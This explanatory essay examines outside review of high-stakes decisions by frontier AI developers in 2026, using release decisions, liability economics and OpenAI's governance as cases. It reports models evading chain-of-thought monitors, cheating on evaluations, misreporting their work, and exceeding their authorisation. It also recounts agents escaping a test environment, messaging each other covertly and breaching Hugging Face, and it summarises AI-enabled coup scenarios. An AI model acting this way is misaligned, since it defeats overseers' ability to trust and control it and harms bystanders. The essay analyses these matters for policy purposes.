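# Outside review of high-stakes decisions by leading AI developers

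## Which decisions are at issue, and what does it mean to review them?

Frontier developers are the few companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest level of capability. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that by May 2026 five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) had voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government office that tests such models. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, also train large models.

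Leading AI developers regularly make high-stakes decisions, meaning decisions that could cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm, mainly to people outside the company. Much of the evidence behind such a decision usually stays inside the company. Reviewing a decision means that someone who didn't make it examines it and gives a judgement on it. A review body is a standing group with that job.

### The decisions

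Release gets most of the public attention, but it comes late. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper on who controls the pace of AI development, describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want developers to keep a record of the earlier ones that made it inevitable. Seven kinds of decision come up repeatedly:

1. Starting or continuing a training run. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release.
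2. Internal deployment, which is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. Staff can give a model real work on the company's own systems weeks before any customer sees it.
3. Release to the general public.
4. Restricted release, either to chosen customers only or with some of the model's abilities blocked.
5. Loosening a safeguard. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, but the company plans to give vetted security specialists access with fewer limits, as the Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт, in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, reported. Each widening of that circle is a decision of its own.
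6. Changing the safety framework, the developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards.
7. Disclosing an incident: whether to do it, when, to whom and in how much detail.

The sixth item can matter more than any single release because it changes the test for every later model. Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Under the old version, the company had to determine, for each model and each type of threat, whether the model required the safeguards of a particular "AI Safety Level". The new version keeps a list of capability thresholds but puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, which Anthropic publishes in regular risk reports. A risk report is a developer's written case that the risk from its models and practices is acceptable. Whether the change made the policy better or worse is debatable, but Anthropic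 wrote the new rules, and its own next model was the first to be assessed under them.

Outsiders can see some of these decisions much more easily than others. They know when a company releases a model, but the company can deploy a model internally, or continue a training run after a worrying sign, without anyone outside knowing there was a choice to make.

### Three release decisions of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, generally available. The announcement came in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report on the model's abilities and safety tests. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability equally useful for defending software and attacking it. Anthropic gave access to a limited set of partner organisations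 that maintain important software, and only for security work.

Anthropic stated in a footnote to the card that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Its assessment under that policy had found that catastrophic risks remained low. So the policy, which outsiders would consult to predict the company's behaviour, did not require the restriction, and different executives could presumably have released the model without violating it. Hatheway concluded that the public is relying on the discretion of a small number of executives. That seems right even if Anthropic chose well.

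Five months later, OpenAI had a similar model, GPT-6 Astra, and released it with restrictions. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of 3 September, the rating means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) described a release to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT subscribers within days.

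OpenAI also disclosed a finding that counted against releasing GPT-6 Astra. Developers watch for misconduct partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. GPT-6 Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that text, and it sometimes evaded the monitors in tests where researchers pushed it to do so. In the model's favour, OpenAI reported that it was less likely than its predecessor to violate safety and security restrictions, and that it drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI itself judged whether the better behaviour outweighed the greater difficulty of monitoring the model.

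OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. At the end of September, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had cancelled the launch over safety concerns. OpenAI confirmed this and gave no new date, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian account of a Reuters story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had improved in some respects but fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what work it had done.

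On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put the gap at nearly two months. In its summary of the new model's safety tests, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* by the newsletter writer thezvi, OpenAI conceded that the model was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. That sounds close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to scrap GPT-6.1. The new model may have been much better than GPT-6.1 on this point and only slightly worse than GPT-6, or OpenAI may have changed its standard. To tell which, an outsider would need the test results for all three models and the standard OpenAI applied to each.

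### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious known failure of 2026 involved no release at all. Hugging Face is a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks, using agents, which are copies of a model that work through a long task with software tools. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. These are the main dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026):

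| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; it later resumes cybersecurity tests |
| 11 July | Agents begin running code on Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert triggers an investigation |
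| 20 July | OpenAI connects its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI, having notified Hugging Face, discloses its involvement publicly |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report; outside investigators publish theirs |

When Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack, it had already reported it to law enforcement. It knew that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent, but not whose agent it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI said five days later that its models were responsible.

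The figures for the agents come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI let in along with a researcher from Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. The 1,200 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in these tests.

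The agents obtained limited private data and some credentials from Hugging Face. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. California's attorney general later sued OpenAI over the incident, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the attack, so a review body with power only over releases would have had nothing to review. The decisions that mattered were to run these tests without the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products, to resume testing after the trouble of early July, and later to disclose. The people in charge of the decision to resume apparently lacked information that colleagues had. OpenAI wrote that the message board's existence was not apparent to the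 leaders who handled the 5 July response, although an internal team had seen such activity in late May.

OpenAI also estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be a little optimistic, since the company had used hindsight to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. It still suggests that a different decision about monitoring, well within OpenAI's technical ability, could have changed the outcome.

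### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens complained that the term had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and his definition is narrower than the common use of the word as general praise for well-run institutions.

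The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a single journalist. The consequences might be a fine, a veto or a ruined reputation. For Bovens, consequences must be possible, but they need not be imposed in a given case or come from the forum itself. He was writing about public bodies, chiefly those of the European Union. His definition describes a company's position equally well, though it leaves open whether a private company owes outsiders an explanation.

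The release of GPT-6 Astra shows what each part of the definition adds. With no obligation to explain itself, OpenAI could have published the good news about the model's conduct and left out the bad news about monitoring, and few people outside the company would have known to ask. If OpenAI had to publish its test results but did not have to justify its decision, readers would know that the model can sometimes evade the monitors, but not why OpenAI thought it acceptable to release the model anyway.

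If OpenAI explained and justified everything to the public, nobody in particular would have the job of replying. This is why Bovens denies that transparency alone amounts to accountability. Publishing a document may help an existing forum, but it does not create one.

A forum that could not ask questions would soon be unable to assess a developer's case. OpenAI cited that drop in flags for serious misbehaviour as part of its case for release. But a model that is better at evading monitors might draw fewer flags for that reason alone. OpenAI would probably answer that the evasion showed up largely when researchers instructed the model to evade, and that other tests also favoured the new model. That may be a good answer, but the forum needs to be able to demand it, and to ask for the underlying data if the answer is too general.

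Without judgement, the forum asks questions and gets answers but never decides whether the evidence was good enough. If it can reach a judgement but no consequences follow, it may find that the release was premature while subscribers keep using the model and OpenAI prepares the next one on the same terms.

Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar distinction between answerability, which a good record of decisions can provide, and accountability, which requires that the explanation can lead to correction or sanction. They think that at most AI laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything. Under Bovens's definition, a laboratory could still be accountable to an outsider who cannot stop a release, because embarrassment counts as a consequence. The definition does not settle whether embarrassment is enough to outweigh the commercial value of a leading model.

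Law can fill some of these gaps. A transparency duty is a legal obligation to give specified information to the public or an authority. Standing is the legal entitlement to bring a particular claim before a court, so a court cannot serve as a forum for someone without it.

### Kinds of review

A decision-maker may decline to follow an advisory judgement but must follow a binding one. If an outside panel had objected to GPT-6 Astra on 2 September and its judgement was advisory, OpenAI could still have launched the model the next day, though it might have had to explain why. A binding judgement would have prevented the launch.

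The difference between advisory and binding review shrinks when ignoring advice has serious consequences. Bovens gives the example of ombudsmen, who usually cannot force an agency to act but can bring their findings to a parliament that can. It also matters whom a review binds. Before using Astra and similar models internally, OpenAI now requires what it calls a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. A failed evaluation should stop the team that wants to use the model, but it does not bind OpenAI as a company in the same way, because OpenAI wrote the rule and can presumably change it.

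A decision can be reviewed before it takes effect (prior review) or afterwards (later review). Bovens treats accountability as mostly retrospective, although he notes that a parliament may make ministers justify their position before they negotiate. With AI models, the choice between prior and later review depends heavily on what a developer can undo. A developer can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot undo what users, or the model's own agents, did in the meantime. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that for decisions that cannot be undone, control is meaningful only if someone can step in before the point of no return.

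Prior review takes time, and the reviewers have to work from predictions. Before Anthropic gave its staff wide access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, it held an internal review of the model's alignment that lasted only 24 hours. This was the first time it had arranged such a pause. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that it found some problems in its safety processes only after it had used the model internally. Reviewers who examine a decision afterwards can look at what happened, as the outside investigators of the July incident did.

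Later review can miss a decision not to disclose an incident, because if the company succeeds in keeping the incident quiet, no later reviewer learns that there was a decision to examine. In July, Hugging Face had already spoken publicly, so people at least knew that an unidentified agent was responsible for something.

A reviewer can also look at a single decision or at the procedure that produced it. For GPT-6.1 Astra, reviewing the decision means asking whether the test results justified shelving the model. Reviewing the procedure means asking who set the standard, whether they set it before the results came in, and who could have waived it. A review of the procedure may require less access to commercial secrets, and its findings also apply to the next model. But a sound procedure can still produce a bad decision, and a decision can be right despite flaws in the procedure. Anthropic's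 restriction of Mythos Preview may well have been right even though, by its own account, the company discovered oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

Neither kind of review judges a decision by its results. Rosenbacke and colleagues want reviewers to ask whether the decision-makers disclosed their evidence, stated their uncertainty, answered warnings in writing and refrained from retaliating against critics. A reasonable decision would pass that test even if it turned out badly. They warn that judging by results can lead a surgeon to turn away the sickest patients to keep his death rate down. An AI developer could similarly run fewer of the tests that might go wrong. Reviewers applying their standard to the July incident would look back to late May and ask who heard that agents were reaching the internet without permission,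 and whether anyone who let the work continue wrote down why.

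## Why should anyone outside the company have a say?

Companies launch products every day without justifying themselves to strangers, and Bovens's definition leaves open why a frontier developer should be any different. The usual argument that it should has four premises:

1. If a high-stakes decision goes badly, people outside the company bear much of the harm.
2. The company gains from going ahead.
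3. Market pressure and the threat of lawsuits don't make the company take full account of the harm to outsiders.
4. Outsiders can't check whether the company judged the risk correctly.

If all of this is true, the people exposed to the risk have no say in the decision and little reason to trust it.

### Who bears the harm and who gets the gain

Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, so the July incident is a small example of harm to a bystander. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) lists larger risks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems. It argues that these risks could come largely from a few company decisions, such as whether to start a large training run.

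Experts disagree about how likely such catastrophes are. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 essay by a former White House staffer, recalls a draft executive order that called catastrophic risk from AI a "purely speculative suspicion". The author thinks that view was a serious mistake. Someone who holds it can still accept the first premise, which is about who would bear the harm, not how likely it is. They would conclude that the chance is too small to justify the trouble of a review.

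The company's gain is easier to establish. According to Hyperdimensional, developers recover a significant part of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Developers also have large bills. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate by The Information that Anthropic entered into computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026.

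Companies have reasons for caution too. A catastrophe would hurt the developer that caused it, and OpenAI was willing to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The question is whether a company's own stake in avoiding a disaster makes it cautious enough.

### An invented example

Suppose a release would earn a company $2 billion, and a catastrophe would cost it its entire value of $500 billion, the most it can lose. The company is honest, knows the chance of catastrophe, *p*, and cares only about its expected profit. It releases the model if the expected loss, $500 billion × *p*, is less than $2 billion, which means *p* is below 0.4 percent.

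Society as a whole, including the company and its customers, would gain $4 billion from the release and lose $10 trillion in a catastrophe. The release is good for society only if *p*, the probability of a catastrophe, is below 0.04 percent, because at that probability the expected loss equals the $4 billion gain.

| Chance of catastrophe | Company's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
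| 0.02% | +$1.9 billion | +$2 billion |
| 0.2% | +$1 billion | −$16 billion |
| 0.6% | −$1 billion | −$56 billion |

At 0.2 percent, the company releases the model and society is much worse off in expectation. This would be true even if the company published its estimate and the estimate was exactly right.

This result depends on the example's numbers. Society stands to lose 20 times as much as the company but to gain only twice as much, and the company is too willing to release whenever the first multiple is larger than the second. If the release were instead worth $80 billion to society, perhaps because it sped up medical research, society's threshold would be 0.8 percent and the company would be too cautious. A good reviewer would then favor the release.

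*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a similar result in a formal model of companies that use AI and risk security breaches. A planner acting for society would face the same problem as the company, except that the losses from a breach would be multiplied by 1 + *e*, where *e* measures the losses that fall on outsiders. (In the invented example, *e* is 19.) The company never deploys less AI than is best for society and often deploys more, sometimes even when fear of breaches has made it deploy less than it would without that risk. But the model includes no extra benefits for outsiders, only losses, so it rules out by assumption the possibility that a company deploys too little.

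*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* found in 2024 that companies defined what was too dangerous to release by what a model could do, and apparently not by how likely or severe the harm would be. That's understandable, because the probabilities are hard to estimate, but it means a company can decide how much risk to impose on other people without stating the amount.

### Can competition or the courts close the gap?

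Customers can leave a company whose product fails them, but a hospital that loses power in a cyberattack doesn't have that leverage if it was never a customer. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) finds that markets discipline companies much less well for catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than their customers. A major accident would also damage the whole industry's reputation, but each developer would bear only part of that damage and so has too little reason to prevent it.

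Competition could also push developers to deploy too early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. A failure by either would ruin both, and each would lose an amount *D*. A developer risks losing *D* if it deploys its system, and it risks the same loss if it waits, because its rival then deploys. *D* therefore cancels out, and only the prize for coming first influences the timing, so a worse disaster doesn't slow the race. Even a developer that counts its own loss in full deploys too early, because the two together would lose 2*D*.

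This result depends on the strong assumptions that the loser gets almost nothing and that the rival will go ahead regardless. In such a race, OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra would have been close to ruinous, but OpenAI returned with a new model in November. Tan also discusses an alternative model, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which developers choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan's model probably describes the last stage of a race better than it describes the AI market of 2026.

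Lawsuits are the more promising remedy, since a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would have every reason to avoid causing it. But a company can't pay more than it has. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, asked whether developers could survive a liability of $20 billion, about the most he thinks insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while several start-ups probably couldn't. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, but he was using figures from mid-2025, and both have grown a great deal since.

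Trout concluded, to his own surprise, that inability to pay isn't the industry's main problem. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, or even $80 billion, in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share matters more. That seems plausible for a $20 billion accident, but no developer could pay for a $10 trillion one, and Trout puts the combined surplus of US property and casualty insurers at only about $1.1 trillion. In the invented example, unlimited liability would change nothing, because the company already stands to lose all it has.

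Legislators may also limit liability. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) described an Illinois bill that would protect developers from suits over catastrophic harm if they hadn't caused it intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Developers would apparently not lose this protection through carelessness alone. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass.

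*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that the debate has focused too much on preventing harm and neglected what happens afterwards. It discusses reforms that would make claims easier to prove, such as requiring the developer to show that its system wasn't defective. These reforms could help many victims of smaller accidents and would make developers more careful about losses they can afford to pay. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also supports a large role for liability, but concedes that tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) acts after harm occurs, so it can't prevent every harm and needs regulation alongside it.

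A government could instead charge for the risk in advance. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the costs of catastrophic risk are missing from companies' release and scaling decisions, and Trout has proposed that governments collect premiums for disasters too large for private insurers. In the invented example, at a 0.2 percent chance of catastrophe, the right charge would be 0.2 percent of the $9.5 trillion that outsiders would lose, or $19 billion, and the company would drop the release. But the government would have to know that the chance was 0.2 percent and not 0.02 percent, and most of the evidence is inside the company. Someone outside would have to review the company's estimate to set the charge.

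### Why the judgement is hard to check

The evidence can be hard to interpret even when nobody is hiding anything. In June 2026, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

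GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate of its ability depends on what one does with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
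|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Each method can be defended. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, so it makes sense to count the attempt as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, in which case 11.3 hours is too low. Counting the attempts as successes exaggerates the model's skill at ordinary programming, although someone worried about cyberattacks might care a lot about its ability to find holes in a test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, even though it seems neutral.

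METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores, that the model wasn't far beyond others of its time and didn't reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had supplied those other scores, so the outside evaluator's conclusion relied partly on the company's own data. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

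With evidence like this, a company that wants to release a model can sincerely believe the 11.3-hour figure, which comes from METR's standard method. Someone who wants to delay the release can just as sincerely prefer 71 hours. In the invented example, the company's threshold was only ten times society's, and an estimate of the risk could easily be wrong by that much, because there is no accepted way to turn either figure into a chance of catastrophe.

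The errors also tend to be underestimates of danger. Trout lists overconfidence and the "winner's curse" among the industry's problems. If several developers estimate the same danger, the first to go ahead is likely to be one that underestimated it.

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because OpenAI had caught and reported the misconduct, which suggested that it would also catch worse misconduct. A sharp drop in misconduct, like the one OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra, could be more worrying, because the model may merely have learned to evade the monitors. METR says that ordinary testing before release can't show whether this has happened, because finding out would take deep access to the company's internal systems.

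An independent reviewer would have had the same three figures but no sales depending on the choice between them. It could also have required OpenAI to state before the test how it would treat cheating. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend this practice, borrowed from medical trials, because otherwise the pass mark tends to shift to fit the result.

### Power in a few hands

A company's leaders may not always mean well. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could allow a small group, or even one person, to seize power in an established democracy. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse, but AI systems could take their place.

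The paper describes several ways this could happen. Political or military leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build a system with a secret loyalty that goes unnoticed in security tests and takes effect once an army uses it. Or a few insiders could keep superhuman AI abilities in weapons design, strategy or hacking to themselves and use them to gain power step by step.

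All of this requires AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials on a large scale, and that its users trust to do it. If such AI is coming, reviewers have to look at more than releases. A model that a company keeps for internal use may be safer for the public in most respects, but it poses more of this particular danger because only insiders can use it. Davidson and his coauthors want audits for secret loyalties and want developers to share powerful systems with several independent parties. Since government leaders are among the possible plotters, handing all the review to a government would be risky.

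A different objection to concentrated power applies even if nobody ever abuses it. Hatheway's complaint about executives' discretion over Mythos Preview doesn't depend on Anthropic having chosen badly. The philosopher Philip Pettit has developed the underlying idea that someone with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could stop being kind at any time. Similarly, the public avoided the risks of a general release of Mythos Preview because Anthropic decided against one, and the public had no way to insist on that decision.

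Everyone depends on other people's discretion, as airline passengers depend on a pilot's. But passengers choose to board, and a pilot can lose a licence. The comparison suggests that developers should have to answer to someone, though it leaves open whether that someone should be able to veto a release.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepts much of this. He told CBS News that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). By 2026, according to The Decoder, he wanted mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency able to block or withdraw models, much as aviation regulators do with aircraft. Some in Silicon Valley suspect him of exaggerating the dangers to help Anthropic's business. That might be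 a reason to read his proposals carefully, but his motives don't affect whether the argument about discretion is sound.

### Objections

One worry is that outsiders know less than the company. Hatheway reports that private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. People who have worked on a model for months may understand it far better than a reviewer who arrives for three weeks. The reviewer might block a safe model, or approve a dangerous one and give everybody false confidence. Hyperdimensional similarly complains that the officials in charge of the US government's vetting in mid-2026 lacked experience of frontier AI, and that no developer could find out what standard it had to meet.

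This is a good argument against ignorant reviewers and against review without stated criteria. Hatheway's answer is to fund independent institutes with their own computing power. A reviewer also doesn't need to understand a model better than its builders to notice that a test is missing or that a warning went unanswered. OpenAI's engineers knew much more about their agents than any outsider did, yet Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that OpenAI took about two months to understand the signs of trouble. An outside reviewer might have been no faster, but would at least have been responsible for asking about those signs.

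Outside review also causes delay. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares slow political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who takes a day to say hello. Developers earn much of their money from a model in its first few months, so Hyperdimensional sees every week of waiting as a threat to their finances, and possibly to the wider economy that now depends on AI investment. The essay adds that safety comes partly from use, because Anthropic can't learn how well its safeguards work on millions of people until millions of people try them.

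Whether a review is worth the delay depends on the risk. Suppose that society's $4 billion gain in the invented example arrives evenly over 20 weeks, and that a four-week review permanently eliminates a fifth of it. The review costs $800 million, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by more than 0.008 percentage points. If the chance was initially 0.2 percent, reviewers would have to remove only one twenty-fifth of the risk. For a minor update with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, the same review would waste hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a strong reason to review few decisions and to start reviews before the model is finished.

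The point about learning from use is harder to answer. A restricted release provides only some of that experience, and Hyperdimensional warns that it leaves the most powerful technology with people who already have the most power. Davidson and his coauthors fear something similar. So a reviewer should ask a company to justify withholding a model as well as releasing one, and shouldn't assume that withholding it is safe.

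Outside review can also expose secrets. A thorough reviewer may learn how a model works, how to get around its safeguards and how the company protects it from theft. If these details leaked, they could help a competitor or an attacker, and the leak couldn't be undone. But a reviewer can test a model without having a copy of it. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, including a version without guardrails, through an interface that OpenAI controlled. The public also doesn't need to see everything the reviewer sees. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving a supervisor the full record of a decision and the public a summary, with a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld. The public would then have to rely more on the supervisor's word.

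If a less careful company in another country would release a similar model next month, stopping a careful developer could leave the world no safer, or make it more dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a company that pauses alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and they report that Amodei sees the perceived need to stay ahead of China as a limit on any slowdown. They also note that in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, so rivals can sometimes accept checks together.

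This objection is strong against a long delay imposed only on one country's developers. It is much weaker against a short review, or against a requirement to record who made a decision and why, since a competitor would learn nothing from that record about how to build a model. The objection also depends on claims about how far behind the rival is and how long the review would take, and a developer that relies on those claims should be willing to let someone check them.

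Finally, nobody elected the reviewers. A panel of experts has no more popular mandate than Amodei does. It could come to serve the companies it reviews, and if it can stop a release, it may deprive millions of people of something useful. Part of the answer is that a reviewer has narrower power than a developer. It can object to a model or delay it, but it can't build one, sell it or use it to seize power. If a dangerous step needs the agreement of two parties with different interests, one bad judgement is less likely to be enough for it to go ahead. A legislature can also decide who appoints the reviewers, require them to publish their reasons and remove them if they do the job badly, as it does with many unelected officials. These measures don't solve the problem entirely, and Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the question of who guards the guardians can never be settled for good.

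## Who inside the company can stop a decision?

A developer's own staff are usually the first to see a worrying test result, and the developer can act on it the same day. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The case is harder when safety staff want to stop and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public:

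1. Who inside the company can refuse, and who takes responsibility for agreeing?
2. Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they object?
3. What will the company do if AI systems start to build new AI faster than people can check the work?

They use "refuse" to mean stopping the work, so a right to raise concerns or ask for a delay doesn't count. Their model is a rocket launch, where the launch director asks each station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. They say a good answer includes a named person, a date from which the arrangement applies, a number that someone else can check, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. They would rather read that a company has never stopped anything than a description of its process.

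A veto can be effective even if nobody has ever used it, because managers may drop their worst plans when they expect a refusal. The paper partly allows for this. It gives the most weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, and a company can test its power to stop a decision without waiting for an emergency.

### OpenAI's chain of decision

If a tester at OpenAI had concluded in August 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was too good at evading the company's monitors to be safe to release, the case would have gone first to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff that reviews evidence on dangerous capabilities and recommends safeguards. In April 2025, Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, chaired the group. Its leaders serve one-year terms, and OpenAI's new Preparedness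 Framework didn't name the members.

The group's judgement is advisory. Under that framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on release and accepts any remaining risk, so Sam Altman could launch the model even if the tester convinced the entire group.

The next level is the Safety and Security Committee, a group of board members that can halt a release Altman has approved. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Altman was a member, and its job was to make recommendations to the full board. By September he had left, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become chair. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business.

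The Foundation's board also has the slower and more drastic power to appoint and remove the directors of the company that runs the business, and those directors can dismiss the chief executive.

Stopping a decision depends on somebody raising the alarm. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures at OpenAI were so "siloed" that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether it had kept the promise. OpenAI replaced the head of its Preparedness team, which was responsible for catastrophic risks, in July 2024, and the successor had left the role by the following spring. The company announced neither change publicly. A tester can't easily object that a release breaks a commitment if few people know what the commitment is or who is in charge of it.

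### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its power to dismiss the chief executive once, on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The directors had the legal authority to remove him. But Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving the board.

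People still disagree about who was right. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review the events concluded that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. Former directors have since testified that he misled them, as Fortune (2026) reported. The directors gave staff little explanation at the time, which made it easy to see the dismissal as arbitrary.

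Even if OpenAI's directors were right about Altman, they needed employees to stay after the vote to remove him. The board had full legal control of the company, but it would have had little left to control if the staff had moved to Microsoft. If a committee instead held back one model for a month, employees wouldn't have to choose between the board and their leader, and most of them would probably stay. This is a guess, but it is a reason to prefer a power over particular decisions to one that works only by replacing people.

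The attempt also backfired. According to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*, Altman's removal and return set off OpenAI's effort to restructure. The company's first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

A legal paper described in Fortune calls this kind of outcome the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted a group of independent directors who would choose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. According to the paper, guardians like these may harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they intended. The events of November 2023 look like an example, although they could equally show that OpenAI's guardians were too weak.

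### The terms of October 2025

OpenAI could not restructure over the objection of the attorney general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, or of California, where it has its headquarters. Delaware's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity" (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025).

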